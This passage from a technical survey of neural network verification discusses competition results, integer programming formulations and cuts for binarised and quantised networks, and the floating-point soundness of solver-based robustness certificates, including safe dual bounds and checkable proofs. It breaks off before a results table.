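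|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branching, cuts | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | logic solver with learned conflicts | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | set propagation, branching | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | set propagation, branching | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | set propagation | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | set propagation with linear programs | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
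| SobolBox | sampling | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

Under the tolerant rule, α,β-CROWN had the best score on every benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the leading tools are converging on branch and bound with bound propagation on GPUs. Integer programming has a smaller role, though α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN, and NeuralSAT uses Gurobi to solve linear programs.

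No ranked tool relied mainly on a general MIP solver, so the scores do not measure how far such a verifier now lags behind. The benchmarks cover aircraft controllers, database indexes and sentence classifiers as well as images, and some of the networks have only a few inputs. The number of solved instances is even less informative than the score, because 1,080 of them concern two sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and the winning team had proposed four of the 16, one of them with outside collaborators.

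SobolBox shows another weakness of the scoring. It samples inputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation, a method its own description calls unsound. Under the strict rule, it received credit for 1,122 such answers, the third most of any tool. The correct answer is usually unknown, so the organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Accepting counterexamples within $10^{-6}$ reduced SobolBox's credited answers to 740. To catch more errors of this kind, the competition included a benchmark in which every property is false but counterexamples are hard to find.

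The α,β-CROWN team's main addition in 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, which works with both input and neuron splitting. It removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the neuron bounds in the rest. The team says the method more than halved both the problem size and the running time when verifying the stability of neural network controllers. A paper on the method was still under review when the competition report appeared.

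## Binarised and quantised networks, 2018 to 2026

A binarised network has weights of −1, 1 and sometimes 0, and its hidden neurons output only −1 or 1. This saves memory and replaces most arithmetic with operations on single bits, so engineers use these networks in small devices. A binarised network needs its own verification because, as *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) points out, it does not necessarily keep the properties of the full-precision network it replaces.

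These networks are the closest to classical 0-1 programming. In a binarised network, the binary variable is the neuron's output, whereas in the model of a ReLU it only records the state of a neuron whose output is continuous. After the first layer, every neuron in a binarised network compares a whole number with a threshold, so a modeller can round the constants, as in a textbook integer program.

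### A threshold neuron in numbers

Code an output of −1 as 0, and leave an output of 1 as it is. Take a neuron with $n$ non-zero weights and bias $b$, and let $x_j$ be the coded value of input $j$. Set $t_j = x_j$ if the weight is 1 and $t_j = 1 - x_j$ if it is −1. Each $t_j$ is then a vote, equal to 1 when the input pushes the pre-activation up. The pre-activation is $2\sum_j t_j - n + b$, and the neuron outputs 1 when this is at least zero. Since the number of votes is whole, the condition is

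$$\sum_j t_j \ge K,\qquad K = \left\lceil \frac{n-b}{2} \right\rceil.$$

With $z$ as the neuron's output, the big-M model is

$$\sum_j t_j \ge K z,\qquad \sum_j t_j \le K - 1 + (n - K + 1)z,\qquad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

For example, a neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and no bias has $K = \lceil 1.5 \rceil = 2$. Its votes are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $1 - x_3$, and the model requires their sum to lie between $2z$ and $1 + 2z$. Without rounding, the limits would be $1.5z$ and $1.5 + 1.5z$. These are also correct for whole numbers of votes, but they give a looser relaxation. With one vote, the true output is $z = 0$, but the unrounded relaxation allows $z$ up to 2/3 and the rounded one up to 1/2.

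Kim and Luedtke prove in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) that the rounded model is correct for any integer biases. First-layer inputs are pixels in steps of 1/255, so the two cases there are only 1/255 apart instead of 1, and rounding tightens the relaxation very little.

### Integer programs as attacks

*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) used integer programming to find counterexamples. Gradient attacks work poorly on binarised networks because the output is piecewise constant in the input, so its gradient is zero or undefined. Attackers usually take the gradient of a smoother substitute network, which can behave quite differently from the real one.

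Their model ties each output to the pre-activation $a$, with limits $L$ and $U$, through

$$a \le U z,\qquad a \ge L(1 - z).$$

If $a = 0$, both values of $z$ satisfy these constraints, although the network always outputs 1, so the model can contain activation patterns that the network never produces. A negative dual bound is still a valid certificate, but one has to check a counterexample by running the network. Rounding removes the ambiguity by requiring at most $K - 1$ votes whenever $z = 0$.

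The exact model became too slow as networks and perturbations grew. With perturbations of up to 0.01 per pixel, Gurobi took an average of 27 seconds for a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds for one with two layers of 200. At larger perturbations, most runs reached the 1,800-second limit. Khalil and colleagues attribute the long solve times to the model's weak LP relaxation.

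They also proposed IProp, a heuristic that works backwards through the layers. The margin between the target class and the current class is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so the signs of the weights give the ideal output for each neuron. IProp then solves a small integer program for outputs of the previous layer that produce as many of these ideal values as possible. Those outputs become the next targets, and the last program looks for a permitted change to the image.

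IProp keeps the neurons that already have their ideal value and tries to change only a few more, initially 5% of the layer, because a small perturbation usually cannot produce every ideal value at once. It halves that number after five iterations without improvement. Among equally good solutions, it chooses the one closest to the current activations. Each layer's problem is still NP-hard, but Gurobi solved it within seconds for layers of 100 to 500 neurons.

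IProp beat an iterated gradient attack on nearly all the networks and perturbation sizes tested, and came close to the exact model where that model could be solved. It cannot certify robustness, because failing to reach a target in one layer does not rule out other activation patterns.

### The hull of one threshold neuron

*Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks* (Han and Gómez, 2021) addresses the relaxation by describing the convex hull of one neuron's inputs and output. Kim and Luedtke later extended this description to biases and zero weights.

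The derivation resembles that of Anderson and colleagues for a ReLU. If the output is 1, there are at least $K$ votes; if it is 0, there are at most $K - 1$. Because $K$ is an integer, letting the votes take fractional values in either case adds no fractional corners. Balas's formulation therefore gives the hull of the two cases, and eliminating the copied votes leaves

$$\sum_j \min(t_j, z) \ge K z,\qquad \sum_j \max(t_j - z,\, 0) \le (K-1)(1-z).$$

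Written as linear inequalities, these become two families with one member for each subset $J$ of the inputs:

$$\sum_{j \in J} t_j \ge (K - n + |J|)\, z,\qquad \sum_{j \in J} (t_j - z) \le (K-1)(1-z).$$

If $J$ contains every input, they are the two big-M constraints. For the neuron with three votes and $K = 2$, the new inequalities are

$$t_i + t_j \ge z \quad\text{and}\quad t_i + t_j \le 1 + z \quad\text{for each pair of inputs}.$$

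The first constraint requires at least one of any two votes to be 1 when the output is 1. The second sets the output to 1 whenever two votes are 1. With votes $(1, 0, 0)$, the big-M model allows $z = 0.5$, whereas $t_2 + t_3 \ge z$ forces $z$ to its correct value, 0.

As with a ReLU, one pass over the inputs finds the most violated inequality in each family. The solver puts input $j$ in $J$ if $t_j < z$ for the first family, and if $t_j > z$ for the second.

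Kim and Luedtke retested these cuts on Han and Gómez's networks, with ten images in which every pixel is black or white. Here ε is the number of pixels that may change. The bound is the average optimum of the LP relaxation, so lower is better:

| Hidden layers | ε | Bound, big-M | Bound, with cuts | Time, big-M | Time, with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 80.7 | 15.9 | 4.5 s | 8.6 s |
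| 128 | 5 | 81.6 | 31.8 | 9.3 s | 49.3 s |
| 128, 128 | 1 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 5.3 s | 16.3 s |
| 128, 128 | 5 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 64.9 s | 1,175.9 s |

The cuts tightened every bound but made every solve slower, even with one hidden layer, where they removed most of the bound's excess. In the last row, the solver also ran out of time on four of the ten images when it used the cuts. The big-M bound for two layers is 45.0 whether one pixel may change or five, so the big-M relaxation is almost insensitive to the perturbation set.

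### Pairs of neurons

Lubczyk and Neto (2024), in *Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming*, described the hull of two neurons in the same layer. Their description applies when the previous layer has an even number of neurons greater than two, every weight is non-zero and there are no biases.

An inequality on two neurons can exclude fractional points that no valid inequality on a single neuron can. Suppose four binary inputs feed two neurons, one with all weights equal to 1 and the other with all weights equal to −1. The first outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1, and the second when at most two are. At least one neuron always outputs 1, so $z_1 + z_2 \ge 1$. But if every input equals 0.5 in the relaxation, the convex hull of each neuron taken separately allows an output as low as 1/3, and the sum can fall to 2/3.

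Lubczyk and Neto propose two ways to generate the cuts. One uses disjunctive programming and the complete description of the pair's hull, and the other uses selected families of facet-defining inequalities. They compared the second with single-neuron cuts in preliminary experiments. Kim and Luedtke report that the LP bound improved somewhat. They then write that this "does translate" into significantly better verification, but the sentence is phrased as a contrast, so they probably left out a "not".

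### Staircase activations

Quantised networks use a few bits per value instead of one, so a neuron's output can take several levels. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) treats such activations as staircase functions, which are piecewise linear functions whose pieces each have slope 0 or a shared slope $s$. They include the ReLU, the threshold of a binarised neuron and any function that rounds to a fixed set of levels.

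Suppose the output is $a_i\, w \cdot x + d_i$ on piece $i$, and let $D^i$ be the part of the input box where that piece applies. With one binary variable $z_i$ per piece, exactly one of which equals 1, the upper side of the hull consists of the inequalities

$$y \;\le\; \alpha \cdot x + \sum_{i=1}^k \Bigl(\max_{x' \in D^i} (a_i w - \alpha)\cdot x' + d_i\Bigr) z_i$$

for every vector $\alpha$. To check one of them, suppose piece $i$ is selected. Then $y = \alpha \cdot x + (a_i w - \alpha)\cdot x + d_i$, and the maximum is at least as large as the middle term. The lower side is analogous. The resulting formulation is ideal and needs no copied inputs.

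As an example, let a neuron round $x_1 + x_2$ to the nearest whole number, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its output is 0 below 0.5, 1 between 0.5 and 1.5, and 2 above 1.5, so $y = z_2 + 2z_3$. A simple model links the levels to the sum by

$$0.5z_2 + 1.5z_3 \;\le\; x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; 0.5z_1 + 1.5z_2 + 2z_3.$$

At $(1, 0)$ the true output is 1, but the relaxation allows 1.5, with $z_2 = z_3 = 0.5$. Choosing $\alpha = (0, 2)$ gives the cut

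$$y \le 2x_2 + z_2 + z_3,$$

which limits the output to 1 at this point. Since $y = z_2 + 2z_3$, the cut simplifies to $z_3 \le 2x_2$. In other words, the sum can reach 1.5 only if $x_2$ is at least 0.5.

To find a violated inequality, the solver must solve a linear program for the best $\alpha$. A general LP solver might need many simplex steps, each taking up to about $n^2k^2$ operations for $n$ inputs and $k$ pieces. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette show that after rescaling, the coefficients on the left-hand side are all 0, 1 or −1 and the feasible set has integer corners. They use this structure to find the optimum in time proportional to $n \log n + \max(k, n)$, then extend the method to general piecewise linear activations.

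A staircase function can jump between levels, but a mixed-integer program of this kind can only represent closed sets, so the model allows both levels at each jump. As with the ties in Khalil and colleagues' model, this keeps certificates valid but can produce a false counterexample. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette report that their cuts shorten exact verification of quantised networks and reduce the share of robust inputs that relaxation-based verifiers fail to prove robust.

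### One model for all wrong classes

Kim and Luedtke made two changes to the integer program for binarised networks, the first of which was to the objective. Earlier work on these networks solved a separate problem for every wrong class, which means searching the same network nine times when the classes are the ten digits.

The margin of wrong class $k$ is linear in the outputs $z_j$ of the last hidden layer. Write it as $r_k + \sum_j d_{kj} z_j$. Kim and Luedtke give each wrong class a binary variable $c_k$ and its own copy $z_{kj}$ of every output, and solve

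$$\max \sum_k \Bigl(r_k c_k + \sum_j d_{kj} z_{kj}\Bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k c_k = 1,\qquad \sum_k z_{kj} = z_j,\qquad 0 \le z_{kj} \le c_k,$$

together with the constraints of the network. If the solver selects class $k$, the copies for all other classes are zero, so $z_{kj} = z_j$ and the objective is the margin of class $k$. This is Balas's device of copied variables, applied only to the last layer. With 100 neurons there, it adds 900 copies. Tjeng and colleagues' model for ReLU networks makes the same choice with big-M constraints.

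The combined model can have a weaker relaxation than the nine separate models, because the shares for different classes can come from different neurons. But it was 3.3 to 6.5 times as fast on average across nine networks. On the largest network, the mean time fell from 2,852 to 711 seconds. The time limit was 400 seconds for each separate problem and 3,600 seconds for the combined one, so the total was the same.

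### Fixing outputs and relating pairs

Their second change adds inequalities that describe the outputs reachable from the perturbation set. They work forwards through the network, keeping a set for each layer that contains every reachable output vector and possibly some others.

The first step, which needs no solver, fixes neurons whose output cannot change, as bound tightening does for stable ReLUs. In the first layer, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so changing the pixels by a total of ε moves the weighted sum by at most ε. Suppose the sum is 31.2, the neuron needs at least 40 to output 1, and ε is 6. The sum can reach at most 37.2, so the output stays 0. In later layers, counting votes is enough. If a neuron needs 50 votes from 100 inputs and earlier fixings rule out 55, it can receive at most 45, so its output is also 0.

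The second step looks for relations between two neurons in the same layer that are not fixed. There are four candidates for each pair:

$$z_i + z_k \le 1,\qquad z_i + z_k \ge 1,\qquad z_i \le z_k,\qquad z_k \le z_i.$$

To prove that neurons $i$ and $k$ can never both output 1, Kim and Luedtke assume that neuron $k$ outputs 1 and maximise the votes for neuron $i$ over the reachable set of the previous layer. If neuron $i$ still falls short of its threshold, the claim is proved. The other three cases work the same way with the relevant outputs reversed. Each subproblem covers a single layer. It needs no big-M constraint because it fixes the output of neuron $k$ instead of modelling both possible values.

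For example, let five inputs feed neurons A and B. All the weights of A are 1, and those of B are −1 for the first four inputs and 1 for the fifth. Let $S$ be the sum of the first four inputs. Without biases, A outputs 1 when $S + x_5 \ge 3$, and B when $S - x_5 \le 1$. Both output 1 if $x_5 = 1$ and $S = 2$. But if an earlier step has fixed $x_5$ at 0, A outputs 1 only if $S \ge 3$ and B only if $S \le 1$, so $z_A + z_B \le 1$. The relaxation does not enforce this inequality, even if we add the hull of each neuron, because it allows both outputs to equal 2/3 when the first four inputs are 0.5.

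A layer of 300 neurons has up to 179,400 candidate inequalities, too many to test one by one. Kim and Luedtke therefore run known inputs forward through the network, along with feasible solutions from earlier subproblems, and discard any candidate that one of the resulting vectors violates. They test the rest in order of how often the collected vectors have the values that would satisfy the inequality, and stop testing a layer after 100 failures in a row. They skip pairs in the first layer, where a permitted change to the image can usually give both neurons the undesired outputs.

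The algorithm starts with the step that takes less computation. It fixes the variables it can by counting, adds the results to the combined model and has Gurobi process only the root of the search tree. If this does not determine the sign of the margin, the algorithm generates two-variable inequalities, uses them to look for more variables to fix in deeper layers, and then starts the full search.

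### Results on nine networks

Kim and Luedtke trained nine digit classifiers with two to four hidden layers and used ten images for each, with a limit on the total change of all pixels. A binary search for the largest ε that each method could certify supplied the problems, so most of them are neither trivial nor hopeless. The next table gives the mean solve time for five of the networks, with the LP gap in brackets. This gap is the difference between the relaxation's optimum and the best margin found, as a percentage of the largest margin that any 0-1 vector in the last hidden layer would give:

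| Hidden layers | Combined model | With single-neuron cuts | With fixing | With fixing and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 29 s (116%) | 32 s (116%) | 6 s (33%) | 7 s (18%) |
| 300, 200 | 780 s (131%) | 843 s (133%) | 58 s (50%) | 63 s (31%) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 296 s (137%) | 378 s (138%) | 62 s (67%) | 30 s (21%) |
| 200, 100, 100, 100 | 268 s (144%) | 377 s (150%) | 84 s (82%) | 36 s (32%) |
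| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 1,184 s (180%) | 1,445 s (180%) | 276 s (109%) | 68 s (14%) |

On the largest network, 11 of 25 problems timed out with the combined model alone, and adding both new steps reduced this to one. Fixing accounts for most of the gain on networks with two hidden layers. The pairs help more in deeper networks, which have more layers in which to find them.

The mean number of search tree nodes also fell, over 445 problems from all nine networks, from 9,228 to 78 with fixing and to about 7 with the pairs. Generating the inequalities took 15 seconds on average with both steps, which was probably longer than the search itself on many problems.

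The certified perturbations remain small. On the largest network, using both steps raised the average certified ε from 2.17 to 3.88, which is less than the total change from turning four black pixels white. On the smallest network, every method certified the same average ε, 7.23.

Kim and Luedtke repeated the tests on the network with layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons for two other ways of measuring the perturbation:

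| Norm | Problems | Combined model | Single-neuron cuts | Fixing | Fixing and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, largest change | 49 | 99 s, 38 solved | 147 s, 35 solved | 101 s, 37 solved | 45 s, 44 solved |
| $\ell_2$, Euclidean distance | 22 | 1,216 s, 12 solved | 1,306 s, 12 solved | 9 s, 22 solved | 10 s, 22 solved |

Fixing alone brought no speedup in the first row, probably because too many first-layer neurons could still change. With 784 pixels, a first-layer sum can change by up to 784ε under a per-pixel limit of ε, but by at most 28ε under a Euclidean limit. At the average ε certified with fixing for each limit, the maximum changes are 19.6 and 6.9. The pairs still helped because two neurons can exclude each other even if neither is fixed.

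### Why single-neuron cuts failed here

Single-neuron cuts slowed the solver on average on each of the nine networks, although they had sped up exact solves of ReLU networks and helped Tjandraatmadja and colleagues verify many more images. Two features of binarised networks help explain the difference.

The cuts are strong only when their inputs are close to 0 or 1. Consider a neuron that outputs 1 only if at least 50 of its 100 inputs equal 1. If 40 inputs equal 1 and the rest equal 0, the big-M model allows an output of up to $40/50 = 0.8$, while the convex hull allows only 0. But if every input equals 0.4, which gives the same total, the hull also allows 0.8. In general, the two give identical limits whenever all the inputs are equal. The relaxation of one layer produces many fractional outputs, and these are the inputs of the next.

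This would explain the retest on Han and Gómez's networks, in which the cuts worked best with one hidden layer and few changed pixels. The inputs there are black-and-white images whose pixel values can hardly move away from 0 or 1. In the main tests, the pixels had 256 levels, so the cuts did not apply to the first layer. Kim and Luedtke also suggest this as a reason for the difference.

The other feature is the range of the inputs. In a ReLU network, a smaller perturbation set narrows the range of every neuron's inputs, which shrinks the neuron's hull. In a binarised network, a hidden output ranges from 0 to 1 until it can be fixed. A neuron's hull therefore covers all combinations of its unfixed inputs, including those that no permitted image produces. The layer-by-layer inequalities exclude such combinations directly. Each inequality is also derived with the previous layer's outputs kept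 binary, so the fractional values of the relaxation do not weaken it.

### Satisfiability solvers

A binarised network can also be described exactly in Boolean logic, which *Formal verification for quantized neural networks* lists as an advantage for both satisfiability solvers and 0-1 programming. Satisfiability solvers decide problems like 3-SAT, but with clauses of any length. To verify an image, one encodes as clauses the network, the perturbation set and the condition that some wrong class wins. If no assignment satisfies all the clauses, the image is robust.

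Some of the clauses are the same as the hull inequalities. For the neuron with three votes and $K = 2$, the inequality $t_1 + t_2 \ge z$ means that $z$ is false or at least one of $t_1$ and $t_2$ is true. A neuron that needs 50 votes out of 100 has about $10^{29}$ clauses of this type, so practical encodings add variables that count the votes step by step. Kim and Luedtke's fixings and pair relations are also clauses, with one and two entries respectively, so a satisfiability solver could use them.

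In 2018 Khalil and colleagues judged satisfiability solvers better than integer programming for verifying binarised networks, because verification only involves finding out whether a counterexample exists, with no objective to maximise. This was before the stronger integer programs were developed, and Kim and Luedtke did not test a satisfiability solver against them. They list four papers from 2018 to 2021 that use satisfiability solvers, all of which limit the change per pixel. They prefer integer programming for its flexibility, since it can also limit the total change with one more linear constraint, or the Euclidean change with a convex quadratic one.

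*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* uses semidefinite relaxations, in which a matrix of variables must have no negative eigenvalues, and so avoids both kinds of search. It treats the inputs as continuous and tests limits on the change to each pixel and on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs.

Work on satisfiability methods has also continued. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that handles the threshold constraints directly and produces a proof that a separate program can check. The solver was nine times as fast as earlier certified methods. It fully certified its answers to 99% of the yes-or-no queries in their benchmark, compared with 62% for the best alternative, and to 86% of the queries about how many inputs satisfy a condition, up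 from 4%.

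## Whether a solver's answer is a proof, 2020 to 2026

A robustness certificate is a mathematical claim, but commercial solvers compute it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to about 16 significant digits. They also accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. A verifier can therefore report that a network is robust when it is not, even if its model is correct. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen in practice when a verifier neglects floating-point error. Gurobi states that it cannot give a mathematical proof that its solution of a mixed-integer program is optimal.

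### Solver tolerances

According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default treats a variable as integer if it lies within 0.00001 of a whole number, and a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by at most 0.000001. Without such tolerances, rounding errors would make the solver reject correct solutions. The tolerances are absolute, so they do not depend on the size of the numbers in the model.

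A big-M constraint multiplies the integrality tolerance by its constant. Suppose a neuron's limits are −10,000 and 10,000, the constants in Cheng and colleagues' plain model, and its pre-activation is −3. The true output is 0. With $z = 0.00001$, which the solver counts as 0, the two upper limits on the output are

$$y \le 10{,}000\,z = 0.1,\qquad y \le -3 + 10{,}000\,(1 - z) = 9{,}996.9.$$

The solver can thus report the neuron as inactive while it outputs 0.1. If the next layer multiplies this output by 5, the error grows to 0.5, which may change the sign of the margin. *Integrality Focus*, from the modelling system AIMMS, calls this a trickle flow.

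Tighter limits reduce the error in proportion. With an upper limit of 10, the false output is at most 0.0001. A neuron known to be stable has no binary variable, so it has no error of this kind. Bound tightening therefore makes the answer more reliable as well as faster to compute. Tjeng and colleagues report that their tight formulation and presolve greatly improved the numerical conditioning of their models. A stricter integrality tolerance also reduces the error but, Gurobi warns, cannot eliminate it.

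A trickle flow adds points to the model, so it tends to produce false counterexamples, which running the network can expose. An error that removes points is more dangerous because it can produce a false certificate. Cook, Koch and colleagues describe errors of both kinds in *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming*. For one chip-verification problem that has no solution, the solvers SCIP and CPLEX returned optimal values of 83, 84 or 91, depending on the settings. CPLEX declared another problem infeasible, which in network verification would mean that no counterexample exists, but it quickly found a solution with presolving turned off.

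### Rounding in the bounds and in the deployed network

Rounding can also corrupt the bounds that a verifier computes before it calls a solver. If a neuron's true upper bound is 0.00000001 and the computed one is −0.00000001, the verifier fixes the neuron as inactive and may remove valid inputs from the model. Solving that model exactly does not restore them. Directed rounding prevents this error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes the computed range slightly wider but ensures that it contains the true one.

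The deployed network also differs from the one in the proof because it rounds after each operation, while the proof concerns a function of real numbers. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the operations. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can bound the real-number network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one. All the verifiers they tested had this weakness. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help unless the deployed network uses it too. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible way to get guarantees for deployed networks.

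Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic setting, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

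### Safe dual bounds

Integer programmers have worked on the solver's part of the problem for longer. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina, in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* (2002), showed how to turn an approximate LP solution into a rigorous bound. Take a linear program in which every variable has limits:

$$\max\ c \cdot x \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax \le b,\quad \underline{x} \le x \le \overline{x}.$$

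Let $y$ contain the multipliers that the solver returns for the constraints, with any negative entries replaced by zero. The slack $b - Ax$ is non-negative at every feasible point, so

$$c \cdot x \;\le\; c \cdot x + y \cdot (b - Ax) \;=\; b \cdot y + r \cdot x,\qquad r = c - A^{\top} y.$$

Each $r_j x_j$ is largest at one end of the variable's range, which gives

$$c \cdot x \;\le\; b \cdot y + \sum_j \max\{r_j \underline{x}_j,\; r_j \overline{x}_j\}.$$

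The bound holds for every non-negative $y$, so inaccurate multipliers can loosen it but cannot make it wrong. The computer only has to evaluate the right-hand side with directed rounding.

Consider again the problem of maximising $5x_1 + 8x_2$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 \le 6$ and $5x_1 + 9x_2 \le 45$. Its relaxation has an optimum of 41.25, with multipliers 1.25 and 0.75. If the solver returns 1.24 and 0.75, then $b \cdot y = 41.19$, which is below the optimum and so is not a valid upper bound. Both entries of $r$ equal 0.01. Since $x_1 \le 6$ and $x_2 \le 5$, the correction is $0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11$, and the safe bound is 41.30.

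With $c = 0$, the same formula can prove infeasibility. If the upper bound on $0 \cdot x$ is negative, no feasible point exists.

According to Keil's *Verified Linear Programming*, the correction takes only $O(n^2)$ operations when all variables have finite bounds, comparable to multiplying a matrix by a vector. The size of the correction depends on those bounds. With 10,000 variables and an error of $10^{-9}$ in each entry of $r$, it is at most 0.0001 if every variable is at most 10 in absolute value, but it can reach 0.1 if the variables can be as large as 10,000. The method suits neural networks because their pixels, neuron outputs and binary variables are all bounded.

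In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in two of the published formulas for safe bounds. More than 30 papers had cited the formulas without reporting the errors. For a problem with a minimum of −18,000, the printed version gave a lower bound of −3,022.57, which is invalid because it is above the minimum. The corrected version gave −18,962.81.

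A verifier needs a safe bound for every subproblem it closes, so the correction has to run inside the solver. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* uses a similar idea to tighten bounds for networks, but it checks dual feasibility only within a tolerance. Some network verifiers use the version of the correction for infeasibility in their proofs.

### Exact branch and bound

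Exact rational arithmetic stores each number as a ratio of two whole numbers and never rounds. It can represent a trained network exactly, because every floating-point weight is such a ratio. Doing every calculation this way is slow, so Cook and colleagues combine it with ordinary arithmetic. They solve each relaxation in floating point and, where possible, use a safe dual bound to close the subproblem. They call the exact LP solver only when necessary, for example when an approximate solution looks integer and might be the best found so far. They cite tests in which an exact LP took two to five times as long as an ordinary one on average.

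The open-source solver SCIP now offers this approach to all users. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, compare its exact mode with the default settings and with a reduced version that has only the features available in exact mode. The table covers the 350 runs on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark library that at least one setting solved within two hours:

| Setting | Solved | Mean time | Mean nodes |
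|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s | 21,109 |
| Floating-point, reduced | 235 | 1,059 s | 14,185 |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 255 s | 2,182 |

SCIP's exact mode takes nearly 11 times as long as its default mode. When both modes use the same features, exact mode takes 2.6 times as long. The features it lacks account for another factor of about four, so much of the slowdown may disappear as developers adapt more of the solver. For now, exact mode generates only Gomory mixed-integer cuts and ignores any added routine that its programmer has not marked as safe. Using the ReLU inequalities of Anderson and colleagues in this mode would first require a separation routine with directed rounding.

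MIPLIB is a general collection, so these results do not show how exact mode would perform on network verification. An exact solver also takes the big-M constants as given, so if they are wrong, it solves the wrong problem.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy point out in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) that an exact solver may still contain programming errors. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) describes it as unrealistic to prove such a large program correct. Cheung and colleagues instead have the solver write a derivation of each result, in a format called VIPR, so that a much simpler program can check it.

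The format allows three kinds of step. The solver may add inequalities with non-negative multipliers, round the right-hand side when everything on the left is an integer, or merge two cases that cover all possibilities. Take the network with inputs between −1 and 1, outputs $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and margin $h_1 + h_2 - 1.2$. Proving $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$ certifies it, and five lines are enough:

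| Line | Assumptions | Result | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ ≤ 0 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | add h₁ ≤ z₁, h₂ ≤ z₂, z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 1 |
| 2 | z₁ ≥ 1, z₂ ≤ 0 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | add h₁ ≤ z₁, h₂ ≤ z₂, z₁ ≤ 1 and z₂ ≤ 0 |
| 3 | z₁ ≥ 1, z₂ ≥ 1 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0 | add the other two big-M limits, 3 times each assumption and 2 times x₂ ≤ 1 |
| 4 | z₁ ≥ 1 | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | merge lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | none | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | merge lines 1 and 4 |

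Mixed-integer rounding needs no extra rule, since its proof also considers two cases for an integer variable.

Hojny and colleagues report that writing and checking a certificate takes no longer than solving the problem. Users can check it with an ordinary C++ program or with one that its developers have proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. The certificate does not cover presolving, the simplifications SCIP makes before the search. A separate method can certify presolving for purely binary programs with integer data, but a ReLU model also has continuous variables. The model's big-M constants are part of the problem statement, so they need separate proofs.

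### Network verifiers that produce proofs

Some network verifiers produce proofs directly. Marabou, which combines case splitting with linear programming, produces a proof tree. Each branching point splits on a neuron's state, and each leaf contains multipliers that prove infeasibility. The check at each leaf applies the safe bound, with $c = 0$, to equations.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give an example with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

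$$o = \mathrm{ReLU}(2i_2 + i_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2).$$

To show that $o \le -2$ is impossible, the proof splits on the second ReLU. If it is active, the multipliers combine the constraints into

$$i_1 - 3i_2 - i_3 - a + o = 0,$$

where $a \ge 0$ is the difference between the first ReLU's output and its pre-activation. The left-hand side is at most $1 - 2 = -1$, so it cannot equal 0. The inactive case is similar.

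The number of splits, and with it the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made Marabou's proofs about ten times smaller on several benchmarks by deleting intermediate results that the conclusion does not need. Marabou's built-in proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Another team has built a formally verified checker, but Isac and colleagues report that it does not support basic optimisations and so works only for small networks.

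PICID adds a satisfiability solver to Marabou and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format. An independent program, Carcara, checks them in arbitrary-precision arithmetic. When PICID rules out a subproblem, it identifies which neuron states the proof depends on and adds a constraint that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. BICCOS finds similar constraints by trial and error.

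The results below are for the parallel version on 16 cores. "Proved" counts the queries for which PICID reported that no counterexample exists:

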